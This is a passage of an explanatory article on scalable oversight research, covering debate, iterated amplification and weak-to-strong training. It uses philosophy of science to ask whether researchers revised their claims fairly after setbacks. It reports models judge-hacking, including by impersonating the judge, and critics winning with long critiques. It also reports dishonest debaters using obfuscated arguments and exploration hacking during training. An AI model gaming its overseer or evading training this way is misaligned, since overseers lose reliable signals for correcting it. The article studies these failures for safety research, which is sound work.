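# Did scalable oversight research move its goalposts after negative results?

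## Debate, weak-to-strong training and the setbacks in dispute

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor, either a person or a smaller trusted AI model, reliably judge or train a more capable AI system. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. No AI system was broadly better than people in 2022, so researchers used stand-ins, such as weak models judging stronger ones, or people judging arguments about a story they could not see.

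Two methods have drawn most of the attention. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. Both have had setbacks since 2020, and researchers have responded with new protocols, new measures of success and arguments that the larger goal is still achievable. People disagree about whether these responses were honest corrections or changed the standard so that failure no longer counted.

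### Where human feedback stops working

Developers train most chatbots partly on human feedback. People compare a chatbot's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how well a person can perform or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. In still harder cases, the answer has flaws too subtle for the person to notice, even with an explanation attached. A long report on public policy or a million lines of new code could easily contain such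 flaws.

Training continues past that point, and the model earns reward for answers that look right. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano warned that when nobody has a correct answer to check against, almost any incentive scheme will favour what sounds plausible to the supervisor over what the model believes is best.

A Google DeepMind experiment reproduced the failure with an AI judge in place of a person. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and only source of reward. After an early improvement, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model was judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by persuasion that does not track correctness. One of its tricks was to insert remarks that impersonated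 the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time.

The team could see it happening because mathematics problems have an answer key, which many tasks lack. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post introducing the paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton call such tasks fuzzy. They point out that even programming is partly fuzzy, because an automatic test can show that code runs correctly but not that other people will be able to maintain it. Judging whether a research direction is promising is even fuzzier.

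### How debate works

Irving and colleagues proposed helping the judge by giving the AI system an opponent. Two copies of a model receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each copy is trained to win.

Debate in this sense is a way of training a model. After training, the developer can use the model's opening answer and skip the argument. People also do not have to judge every round, since another model can learn to predict their verdicts.

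The proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their example, two debaters argue over where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known none of this beforehand and does not have to list every consideration about both places, because the debaters pick out the line of argument that matters. The debate ends when one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

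The possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large for a person to read, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both sides are strong and want to win, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree. In the same way, a novice at the board game Go who cannot evaluate the moves can work out which of two professionals is better by watching them play and counting the score.

Irving and colleagues also formalized the idea. Suppose the judge can only run computations whose running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the question. This judge can settle problems in the class NP by checking one answer with its supporting evidence. If the same judge watches a debate with optimal play, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is much larger.

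For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2^n, and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves is also false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks a part with a false count, and after about n rounds they reach a single number, which the judge can test. When n is 100, this takes about 100 rounds instead of 2^100 checks. This works only if Bob knows which half has a false count. The theorem assumes he does, because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

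In 2018, there was little evidence for debate. In their paper's one experiment, Irving and colleagues had two agents reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. The classifier identified the digit from six pixels 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without the debate. They left debates in ordinary language, with human judges, to later work.

### Task decomposition, debate's sister method

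Iterated amplification uses the same kind of tree differently. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained the procedure to the podcaster Daniel Filan in 2021. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones. To plan a holiday, for example, they might ask what flights cost, which climates would suit them and whether their passport is ready. A model first learns to imitate people answering these smaller questions. A person then answers a larger question by giving its parts to that model, and a second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. Each repetition adds a layer, until one model imitates a very large team of people, each doing a small piece of work they can manage.

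In amplification, the developer builds the tree from its parts, while in debate the two sides follow one branch down. This makes debate much easier to test with people. Barnes remarked that a tree of 30 questions needs 30 participants who do not know the whole context, whereas a debate needs two debaters and a judge. This may partly explain why most of the experimental setbacks on record are for debate.

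### How weak-to-strong training works

Debate and amplification are meant to improve the supervisor's judgment, while weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor as it is and relies on what the stronger model already knows. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) introduced the method with an analogy to people supervising superhuman systems. People will be the weak supervisors in that situation, which nobody can study yet, but researchers can already study a small model supervising a large one. The large model may avoid copying the small one's mistakes because it has usually picked up the relevant ability in its earlier training on text, and imperfect labels may be enough to show it which task its trainers want done. When a strong model trained this way does better than its supervisor, the result is called weak-to-strong generalization.

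*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual experiment in three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The standard measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

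$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{weak score}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, a strong model trained on correct labels gets 90%, and the student, the same strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, gets 75%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. If the student does worse than its supervisor, its PGR is negative.

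In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. To reach that level, the team had to encourage the large model to keep its own answers when they conflicted with the labels.

Two properties of PGR matter for the dispute. It is a ratio, so the same figure can stand for a large gain or a small one. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of a gap, which came to about two percentage points of accuracy. They measured that gap from a model trained on the judge's verdicts without debate, rather than from the weak supervisor itself. PGR also requires correct labels for the ceiling and for scoring, so nobody can compute it on tasks where correct answers are unavailable, which are the tasks the method is for.

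The scope of the term "scalable oversight" varies. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists generalization and scalable oversight as separate candidates for training AI systems on fuzzy tasks. Kenton and colleagues use the term more broadly, counting weak-to-strong generalization as one of several scalable oversight proposals.

### What went wrong, and what researchers did next

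The 2020 setback came from trials in which Barnes and Christiano had people who knew physics debate physics problems in front of judges who did not. The debaters used several dishonest tactics, and the team changed the rules to block them. The team could not block the obfuscated argument, which supports a false conclusion and has a flaw that neither debater can locate, though both know the conclusion is false. Bob then knows that Alice's count of primes is wrong but doesn't know which half to challenge. Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hope for debate "overly optimistic" and thought that iterated amplification might face the same limit. Theorists have since designed new protocols. The one in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, builds on the principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. In 2025 UK AISI, the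 British government's AI Security Institute, presented prover-estimator debate as an answer to obfuscated arguments in particular.

The next two setbacks concern whether debate helps a judge in practice. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people debate reading-comprehension questions, and the debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. Julian Michael, then a researcher at New York University, described his group's response in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The group hired competitive debaters and found that debate did better than consultancy, a baseline in which a single adviser argues to the judge with no opponent.

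Anthropic's attempt to train debaters in 2023 is harder to classify. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, say it failed to show a significant increase in the judge's accuracy, and present their own gain of four percentage points as the first success. Radhakrishnan's original report, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, calls the protocol promising. Judges did become more accurate there, but they were being trained too, and Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. Trusting debate with stronger models would require that link, so "failed" fairly describes only part of the result.

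It was already clear when OpenAI announced weak-to-strong training that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. Reward models learn from this data, and they bring human judgment into the training of a chatbot. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the full paper by Burns and colleagues, already included a partial remedy. An extra round of training on the same data, this time in generating text, raised PGR on the reward-modelling task.

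Jan Leike, a co-author of that work who later moved to Anthropic, reported a broader disappointment in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that Anthropic had spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress and did not really know why. Leike argued that this need not prevent the development of an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research at about human level or above, because progress in many areas of the field can be measured, in some of them with PGR. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike co-led, had already announced the goal of building such a system in July 2023. Leike restates that goal in the essay and adds that people will be able to read and understand the system's work as long as it is at human level.

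Two more setbacks followed in 2026. When Kenton and colleagues added an opponent to their mathematics experiment, the opponent at first became the one doing the hacking, winning nearly every round with long critiques that impressed the judge. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer restored the balance between the two sides, and debate then did better than training without an opponent. The team concedes, however, that a short critique cannot always explain a subtle error.

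In the other case, Anthropic set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), report that the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on small models, where Anthropic's human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. When one of the agents' better methods was tried on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's own preferences badly, and they list other ways of doing so that they had not tried. In August 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up in which a weaker Claude model tried to correct alignment failures in a stronger one. This task is closer to the eventual use, but the follow-up did not retry the method that had shown no clear gain on Sonnet 4.

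| Year | Setback | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano find obfuscated arguments they cannot block | Doubly-efficient debate (2024); prover-estimator debate (2025) |
| 2022 | Debates between people do not significantly improve judges' accuracy | Expert debaters, and consultancy as the baseline (2023) |
| 2023 | Debate training at Anthropic shows no strong link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy | New training run by Arnesen and colleagues, with a four-point gain (2024) |
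| 2023 | Weak-to-strong training does poorly on reward modelling | Extra training in generating text, a partial remedy in the same paper (2023) |
| 2025 | Little progress on fuzzy tasks at Anthropic | Argument that the automated alignment researcher, a goal since 2023, may be reachable all the same (2026) |
| 2026 | Critics in debate training hack the judge | Word limits on critiques (2026) |
| 2026 | A weak-to-strong method that worked on small models gives no clear gain on a production model | Follow-up in which a weaker Claude works on a stronger model's alignment failures (2026) |

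Nearly all of these setbacks became public because the people trying to make the methods work reported them. That is to their credit, but researchers can report a result openly and still quietly change what it was supposed to show.

People arguing over this record tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether the researchers revised their claims fairly, admitting what had failed and exposing the new claim to new tests, or changed what counted as failure after seeing the results. The second is whether the setbacks show that alignment is hard, in the sense that present methods and their foreseeable improvements will not align systems far more capable than people. Answering one does not settle the other. Barnes and Christiano explicitly withdrew a hope, and the obstacle they described may still be a grave one. A team could also change its measures to protect a favourite method while the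 problem turned out to be quite tractable by another route.

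## How to tell a moved goalpost from a legitimate revision

A researcher whose prediction fails can give up the idea, repair it or look for a fault in the experiment. All three are ordinary in science. Philosophers have argued since the 1930s over which repairs are fair. Karl Popper, Imre Lakatos and Deborah Mayo offer rules definite enough to apply to the research record on debate and weak-to-strong training.

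### Popper, Lakatos and Mayo on fair revision

Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule something out. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his 1934 book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he lists four ways of saving a theory when something it ruled out happens anyway. Its defenders can add an ad hoc hypothesis, meaning one that serves only to remove the conflict, change their definitions, cast doubt on the experimenter, or cast doubt on the theorist. Popper restricts each move. Defenders may add a hypothesis only if the theory then rules out more than it did before. They may redefine a term openly, but they must then examine the result as a new theory. To reject a repeatable experiment, they need a counter-experiment. They may not rely on a promise that someone will find a missing derivation later. Popper also warned that it takes a reproducible effect, not a few stray results, to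 refute a theory. One of his own examples shows how hard these judgments are. He wrote that the Lorentz–Fitzgerald contraction hypothesis, on which moving bodies shrink slightly in the direction of travel, had no testable consequences. He later added a footnote calling this a mistake, because the hypothesis was merely less testable than Einstein's special relativity.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, judged whole series of theories. A research programme, in his sense, has a hard core of assumptions that its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they may change. In his invented example, astronomers find a planet slightly off its Newtonian path. They keep Newton's laws, propose that another, unseen planet is pulling on it, calculate where that planet should be and build a telescope to look for it.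 When they find nothing, they propose that a cloud of dust hides it and send a satellite to check. Lakatos allows all of this because each step adds a claim that an instrument could contradict. He calls a programme progressive if each version predicts more than the one before and some of the extra predictions come true at least occasionally. A programme degenerates when its members only redescribe their failures, or explain after the fact what a rival predicted. Even then, Lakatos would abandon the core only if the decline lasted and a better rival was available, and he wanted critics to treat young programmes leniently.

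Mayo looks at the test more than the theory. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), her minimum requirement is that a result that agrees with a claim doesn't count as evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement even if the claim were false. For good evidence, the claim must also pass a test that it would very probably not have passed so well had it been false. One of her cases is a set of cancer trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, which relied on a model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would help a patient. Its developers had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted best. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance. Anil Potti, one of the developers, dismissed their finding because they had not used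 his method. Mayo forbids any procedure that lets a researcher dismiss a failure in this way whatever the data are. She is more permissive than Lakatos about when a hypothesis is formed. She allows a researcher to use the same data to form a hypothesis and to support it, provided that the procedure would have exposed a mistake.

### Refuting a protocol and refuting an agenda

Arguments about scalable oversight often run together two claims. One is that a particular protocol works. The other is that some protocol of this kind works, which is what people need to believe in order to keep a research agenda going. If $W(p)$ means that protocol $p$ lets a weaker supervisor judge reliably across the tasks its designers have specified, the two claims are:

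$$\text{Protocol: } W(p_1) \qquad\qquad \text{Agenda: } \exists p\; W(p)$$

One failure can refute the protocol claim, because that claim covers every task in its range. If the designers say that a true answer known to the debaters can always win, one such answer that reliably loses proves them wrong. Refuting the weaker claim that judges become more accurate on average takes an experiment that was large enough to detect the improvement and found none.

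No number of failed protocols can refute the agenda claim, because after $p_1$ to $p_{50}$ have failed, $p_{51}$ might still work. Popper pointed out that no observation can falsify a statement that says only that something exists. Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, quotes Popper's example of the philosopher's stone, a substance that turns base metals into gold. If a powder fails to change lead into gold, we learn only that this powder is not the stone. Popper did not think such claims were worthless, and he counted the claim that the stone exists among the most influential in the history of science.

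An impossibility proof could refute the agenda claim, since it would rule out all protocols of the relevant kind at once. But the proof would have to define that kind exactly, and researchers could then look for a protocol just outside the definition. That may be sensible, because a proof shows which assumption they have to drop. But if they change the definition after every proof, nothing can refute the agenda claim again.

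A field can seem to keep moving its goalposts even if no team behaves badly or moves its own. Suppose that over ten years, five teams each propose a protocol, say what would refute it, run the test, report that the protocol failed and withdraw the claim. Every team has followed Popper's rules, and a sixth can still start work without contradicting anything the others found. An outside observer may reasonably complain that the goalposts never stop moving.

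It can be hard to establish that even one protocol has failed. An experiment on debate assumes that the debaters are skilled enough, that the judge is competent and that the questions suit the method. A bad result shows that the protocol or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) describes how researchers committed to a type of model may respond to poor results by blaming a lack of computing power or data.

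People who explain away negative results are sometimes right. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's was measured at 35.5, and Prout's followers blamed impure samples. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. Chlorine did turn out to be a mixture of two forms that chemical methods could not separate, but physicists in Ernest Rutherford's circle worked this out only after 1910. Lakatos concludes that there was never any reason to eliminate Prout's programme, though the case is less reassuring for anyone who needs an answer within a few years.

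This also doesn't justify keeping the same confidence in the agenda after every failure. A serious attempt has some chance of succeeding if a working protocol exists and none if it doesn't, so each failure should lower confidence, and by more when the attempt had a better chance. The only exception is an attempt that would have had no chance even if a working protocol exists, and researchers rarely describe their own protocols that way beforehand. They may also learn something from a failure, such as the exact location of a flaw, that raises their confidence by more than the failure lowered it, but then they can say what they learned.

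Lakatos's lenience applies only to whether to keep working on an unrefuted agenda. A developer who trains a powerful system with a particular protocol is relying on that protocol, and the possibility that a better one exists doesn't protect them if it fails.

### Five tests for a revision

Lakatos's standards are slow to give a verdict on a whole programme. *String Theory and General Methodology* (2009) objects that under his rules people can defend both quitting and carrying on as rational. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) adds that the state of a programme usually becomes clear only in hindsight, although Lakatos also hoped to spot trouble in current ones. He did insist on one thing that people can check at any time, which is that rivals' scores be on public record. A single revision is easier to judge than a programme, because it has a date and leaves documents behind.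 Five questions bring the philosophers' rules and the logic of agendas to bear on it:

1. Did the researchers admit the failure in the terms they had originally used?
2. Did they keep the old standard beside the new one?
3. Does the revision predict something new that could fail?
4. Did they state the limitation before the result?
5. Did their confidence change, or the resources they put into the approach?

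Popper's ban on quiet changes of meaning implies that a team has to admit a failure in the terms of its original claim. If the team said that its protocol would make judges more accurate, and the protocol didn't, the team has to say so. "We learned a great deal about how judges behave" may be true and interesting, but it is not an admission that the protocol failed.

Psychologists have the best figures on how often researchers abandon a standard they had set. Many now preregister their studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, van den Akker and colleagues (2023) examined 459 preregistered studies and found that more than half of the articles had added or omitted hypotheses. Claesen and colleagues (2021) examined 23 papers and found that 21 departed from their preregistered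 plans and only one disclosed every departure.

Departing from a research plan can be justified. Daniël Lakens, in *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024), includes missing information and false auxiliary hypotheses among the reasons to do so. Willroth and Atherton argue in *Best Laid Plans* that a plan keeps its value if researchers document their departures openly. An oversight team may likewise find that its old measure was poor. If it reports results on both the old and new measures, readers can tell whether the protocol improved or only the measure changed.

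Lakatos required a revision to yield a new prediction, but some new predictions are almost sure to come true. For example, researchers could predict that the next generation of models will do better with their protocol, but that generation will probably do better at most things. Mayo's correction is to count a successful prediction in the revision's favor only to the extent that it would probably have failed if the revision were worthless.

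Stating a limitation before the result is known removes the suspicion that it was made up to excuse the result. Lakatos noted that Isaac Newton first worked with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun. Newton knew that this model was false and roughly what would have to replace it, so its failure didn't embarrass him.

Scholars disagree about how useful it is in general to state hypotheses and plans in advance. Lakens defends preregistration because it helps people evaluate how severe a test was, and Mayo quotes him with approval in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026). Rubin (2025) replies that preregistration does not help with this on Popper's approach, or on Mayo's when the plan allows departures. Mayo concedes that a researcher who fixes a hypothesis in advance can still interpret or report the results selectively.

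An early warning should therefore count only if it is specific, because a warning like "This may not work in every setting" would excuse any result. A revision can do badly on this test and still be legitimate, since researchers are not at fault for missing a problem that nobody could have foreseen. A dated record helps in such cases. The Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* points out that when researchers declare their changes only at the end, readers have to take their word for when and why they made them.

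The question about confidence and resources follows from the argument that each failed attempt should lower the estimated odds that the agenda will succeed. The evidence is usually thin because few researchers publish a probability before and after an experiment, and staffing, funding and public statements are rough substitutes. A laboratory may even have good reason to spend more after a failure, for example because the problem has turned out to be harder and is no less urgent. It should then give that reason and not present the larger budget as a sign that the method is doing well.

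Two of the tests matter more than the other three. A revision that hides the failure, or that no result could count against, is a moved goalpost even if it passes the other three. A team that admits its failure and makes a risky new prediction can have revised its claim fairly even if it neglects the others.

### One invented protocol, revised twice

Suppose a team proposes a protocol called split review. A strong model answers questions about long contracts and divides the argument for each answer into ten parts. Ten copies of a weak model each check one part without seeing the others, and the team accepts the answer if all ten approve. The weak model alone judges 70% of answers correctly. The team predicts that split review will raise this to 90%.

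On 1,000 contracts with known answers, the figure is 71%, which is within the noise. Most of the wrong answers that got through contained two parts that contradicted each other, and no checker saw both. The team could respond in either of these ways:

| Test | Fair revision | Moved goalpost |
|---|---|---|
| Failure admitted in the original terms | "We predicted 90% and got 71%. Split review does not work as we described it." | "Split review showed promise. Accuracy was never its main purpose." |
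| Old standard kept beside the new | Reports accuracy for every later version, along with the share of contradictions caught | Reports only how often repeated checks of the same part agree |
| New prediction that could fail | Extra checkers for all 45 pairs of parts will bring accuracy to 85% on fresh contracts, with nearly all of the gain on contradictions | "Stronger models should do better," with no figure or date |
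| Limitation stated before the result | The original plan warned that checkers might miss contradictions between parts | The team says afterwards that contracts were never a suitable test |
| Confidence or resources changed | Lowers its estimate that the approach will ever be fit for use from 60% to 45%, and moves one of three engineers to a rival method | Keeps the estimate at 60% and all three engineers in place |

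Now suppose that the pairwise checkers bring accuracy to only 76%. The repair was still a fair revision, because anyone can see that it fell short. The team that switched to measuring agreement does not risk a visible failure, because its checkers are copies of one model with the same blind spots and would agree about as often even if split review did nothing. In Mayo's terms, measuring their agreement does not test split review. The team has given up its evidence by moving the goalpost, but it may still be right that stronger models will rescue the protocol.

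Real revisions are rarely so clean. The fair team might not have foreseen the problem with contradictions, and its prediction about the pairwise checkers would be just as risky without that early warning. Dropping the accuracy figure would hurt its case far more, because nobody could then compare the two versions.

### Why motive is not a test

None of the five tests depends on motive, although people who accuse researchers of moving the goalposts often mean that they did it on purpose, to protect a career, a grant or a company's plans. Lakatos saw nothing wrong with "a group of brilliant scientists conspiring" to pack everything they could into a favourite programme, as long as the programme kept successfully predicting new facts. A sincere researcher can also come to believe that accuracy was never the point, and the new measure will be just as uninformative as one chosen cynically.

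Popper asked scientists to make sincere attempts to refute their theories. Mayo explains in *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) that he did not mean sincerity as a state of mind, and that sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough. The attempt must be one that would have found the flaws if they existed.

Motives are also hard to observe, and people on any side can be accused of bad ones. A laboratory that sells AI systems has an interest in believing that people will be able to supervise them, and a critic who has warned for years that they won't has a reputation at stake. Such interests are a good reason to read someone's revisions closely, but they don't show whether a revision is fair, because a laboratory has the same interest when it revises fairly as when it doesn't.

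## The case that the revisions were ordinary scientific progress

Defenders of debate can build most of their case from what its researchers wrote at the time. The researchers had seen the difficulty coming, and they found and published the main failure themselves. They dealt with earlier flaws by changing specific rules, and they said which flaw they could not fix. Their later papers state what remains unsolved. Defenders can also argue that designing a protocol is a kind of engineering, in which everyone expects early versions to fail. This argument matters most because it is the one that justifies carrying on after a failure.

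### A failure the team had defined in advance

In early 2020, about ten months before the post on obfuscated arguments, *Writeup* described how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues were testing debate at OpenAI. The debaters argued over physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Judges had at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide, and the team wanted them to be right more than 90% of the time. It had first planned to check only whether debate beat two baselines, one of which was the judges' accuracy before they read anything. The switch to the 90% target made failure easier to see, and the team made it because it wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage and because the target was quicker to measure.

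The team also said that a negative result would ideally be a precise problem showing that debate cannot work for some class of questions or, failing that, a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably wins. In December Barnes and Christiano reported something close to this, and they admitted the failure in the terms of the original claim. They had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion backed by steps a person can follow, even if the whole argument was far too long to read. They now thought that judges could trust only conclusions that the debaters' own computing power was enough to verify.

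The researchers were open about the result, but their evidence for it was limited. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown that dishonest debaters can produce obfuscated arguments. It had written a number of them, looked them over and concluded that someone with practice could do it. The December post also gives no figure for judges' accuracy, so readers cannot tell how far the final rules fell short of 90%. A defender can reply that the researchers gave up a hope on weaker evidence than they would have required from a critic. This is to their credit, but it left the failure unmeasured and so easier to dispute later.

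### How early the warning came

Barnes and Christiano wrote that Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, but the document they linked to is private. Barnes also told Filan that the 2018 proposal had recognised that playing a debate perfectly might take more computation than the debaters have. These warnings are too general to support the case much. A sceptic could even cite them against it, since researchers who knew that their theory assumed unlimited computing power had less reason to be hopeful about real debaters.

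The early 2020 report is better evidence because it describes the obfuscated argument itself, under the name "long computation problem". Barnes ran into one while arguing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, implied that one pipe would squirt farther, and she could not find the mistake in it.

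Barnes and colleagues named this as the next problem to work on. The public record therefore contains a specific warning ten months ahead, but only a vague one years ahead. In December, Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create such situations in ordinary language and make them look like honest play.

### Seven flaws and the rules that answered them

The December post lists the flaws that the team thought it had dealt with:

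| What went wrong | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered away from their weak points | Structured rounds, each about a single disputed claim from the round before |
| Claims that were individually true gave a misleading impression together | An extra question in each round about which answer the claims support |
| Some claims were neither clearly true nor clearly false | Judges choose the better of two answers |
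| Debaters changed the meaning of a phrase to suit the challenge | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| Debaters returned to the same question for ever | Debaters pay a little of their score to choose the next topic |
| Overconfident debaters usually beat honest ones | A score that punishes overconfidence |
| Honest debaters knew that two claims could not both be true, but not which was false | Debaters judge each claim on the assumption that the opponent's earlier claims are true |

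Cross-examination shows how specific these changes were. In one debate, a dishonest debater claimed that an iceberg's displacement increases when the air inside it escapes, making the water spill over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater switched to whichever meaning was safer. Under the new rule, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. The copy does not know which step is under attack. If it always gives the same answer, the opponent attacks the step that answer makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

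The rule on overconfidence follows from arithmetic. Suppose one debater says a claim is 99.99% likely to be true, and the other gives the honest estimate of 98%. If the judge rewards whoever came closer, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, it gains about 0.02 points on its opponent in each of those cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the others, so it loses on average.

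Critics can point out that some repairs caused new problems. Ambiguity became especially troublesome once the team introduced structured rounds, because debaters had to refer to unfamiliar concepts in very few words. Barnes and colleagues also thought that the game with cross-examination had no equilibrium, a set of strategies that every player would be content to keep. That would be a serious problem for a method justified by the claim that honesty wins at equilibrium.

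The team did more than block individual tricks, since it had a proof that cross-examination extends what an ideal debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. Barnes and Christiano were also open about the remaining problem, writing in their opening summary that they had no fix for obfuscated arguments.

### Limits that researchers state but do not test

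Later researchers were similarly open about the limits of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the original framework assumed an honest debater who could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Their conference slides list obfuscated arguments and biased human judgement as future work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives a partial argument that a system trained through debate would be safe, and lists both problems among its assumptions.

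Sam Bowman, who worked on debate at New York University and Anthropic, openly narrowed the aim in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Bowman wanted judges to settle a question only when they fully understood why the answer was right, and accepted that many debates would end without a verdict. This version does not help when even the simplest correct argument is too complex for any human judge, and Bowman noted that the 2018 proposal had aimed at such cases. The narrower claim can still be proven wrong, because every confident wrong verdict counts against it.

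However, researchers can state a limitation for years without finding out how much it matters. Bowman warned that blind spots in human judgement might undermine the whole approach and said there was little good evidence on how worried to be. In 2025 UK AISI still listed as open problems systematic human error and whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice, more than four years after Barnes and Christiano described such arguments. Irving has written that the experiments since then were too underpowered to detect the problem. Readers knew what the protocols had not solved, but they had little more evidence about it than in 2020.

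### Which failures would be fatal

Irving has also proposed a way to tell a failed protocol from a failed approach. With unlimited time, people could examine every branch of the argument tree instead of a single path. Debate is meant to deliver the result of that full evaluation at a fraction of the cost. Irving splits the safety of the method into two questions:

1. Would the full evaluation be safe, including every slightly altered version of it?
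2. Does training with debate produce one of those versions?

The problems of 2019 and 2020 mostly concern the shortcut of not checking every branch of an argument. People who checked every branch would keep track when a debater changed the subject, and they would eventually find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Such failures can therefore rule out a particular protocol while the general approach remains viable.

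Systematic human error is a more fundamental problem. If people would reach the wrong answer even after examining every branch, a perfect debate would only lead them to it faster, as would any other protocol that only imitates their judgement. Irving accepts that bias can break the scheme in this way even before training is considered, but thinks a protocol might compensate for some kinds of bias. One idea, described in a reply to UK AISI's agenda, is to assume that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions and have the protocol check whether errors in that share could reverse the answer. If they could, the protocol reports that it is uncertain.

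Separating the full evaluation from the shortcut gives proponents a principled reason to call the 2020 failure serious but not fatal. But nobody can run the full evaluation on a hard question and directly observe whether it is safe, so proponents can always blame the shortcut. Failures of the shortcut still count against the approach, because a safe full evaluation is useless if every practical shortcut misses the flaw.

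### Why the Institute carried on

In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team argued in detail for continuing this work, but did not claim that debate worked. It wrote that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence, and that theory predicts obfuscated arguments will keep debate from converging to approximate honesty.

The team planned to write out the argument a developer would need to show that a system is honest, and to look for steps that nothing yet supports. It would then fund specialists in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science to work on those steps. The team wanted proofs that training would produce the required behaviour given enough good data, time and network capacity, and evidence that real training gets close. It thought experiments on current models might be too weak on their own and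 full formal verification might be too hard.

Some of this work would be useful even if debate failed. One listed problem is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain behaviours during training so that training cannot reinforce them. This could undermine many other training methods too. A commenter who did not expect debate to succeed welcomed the agenda for this reason.

The team added that most of the problems can be worked on separately, and that the existing problems could provide work for ten times as many theorists. This helps with recruitment but makes the state of the whole plan harder to judge. The debate argument requires four claims to all be true, including that the game rewards correct answers and that the system behaves the same way after training. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the argument would have a 41% chance of holding.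 Several groups could report good progress while another found a problem that made the whole plan fail.

### When repair stops being engineering

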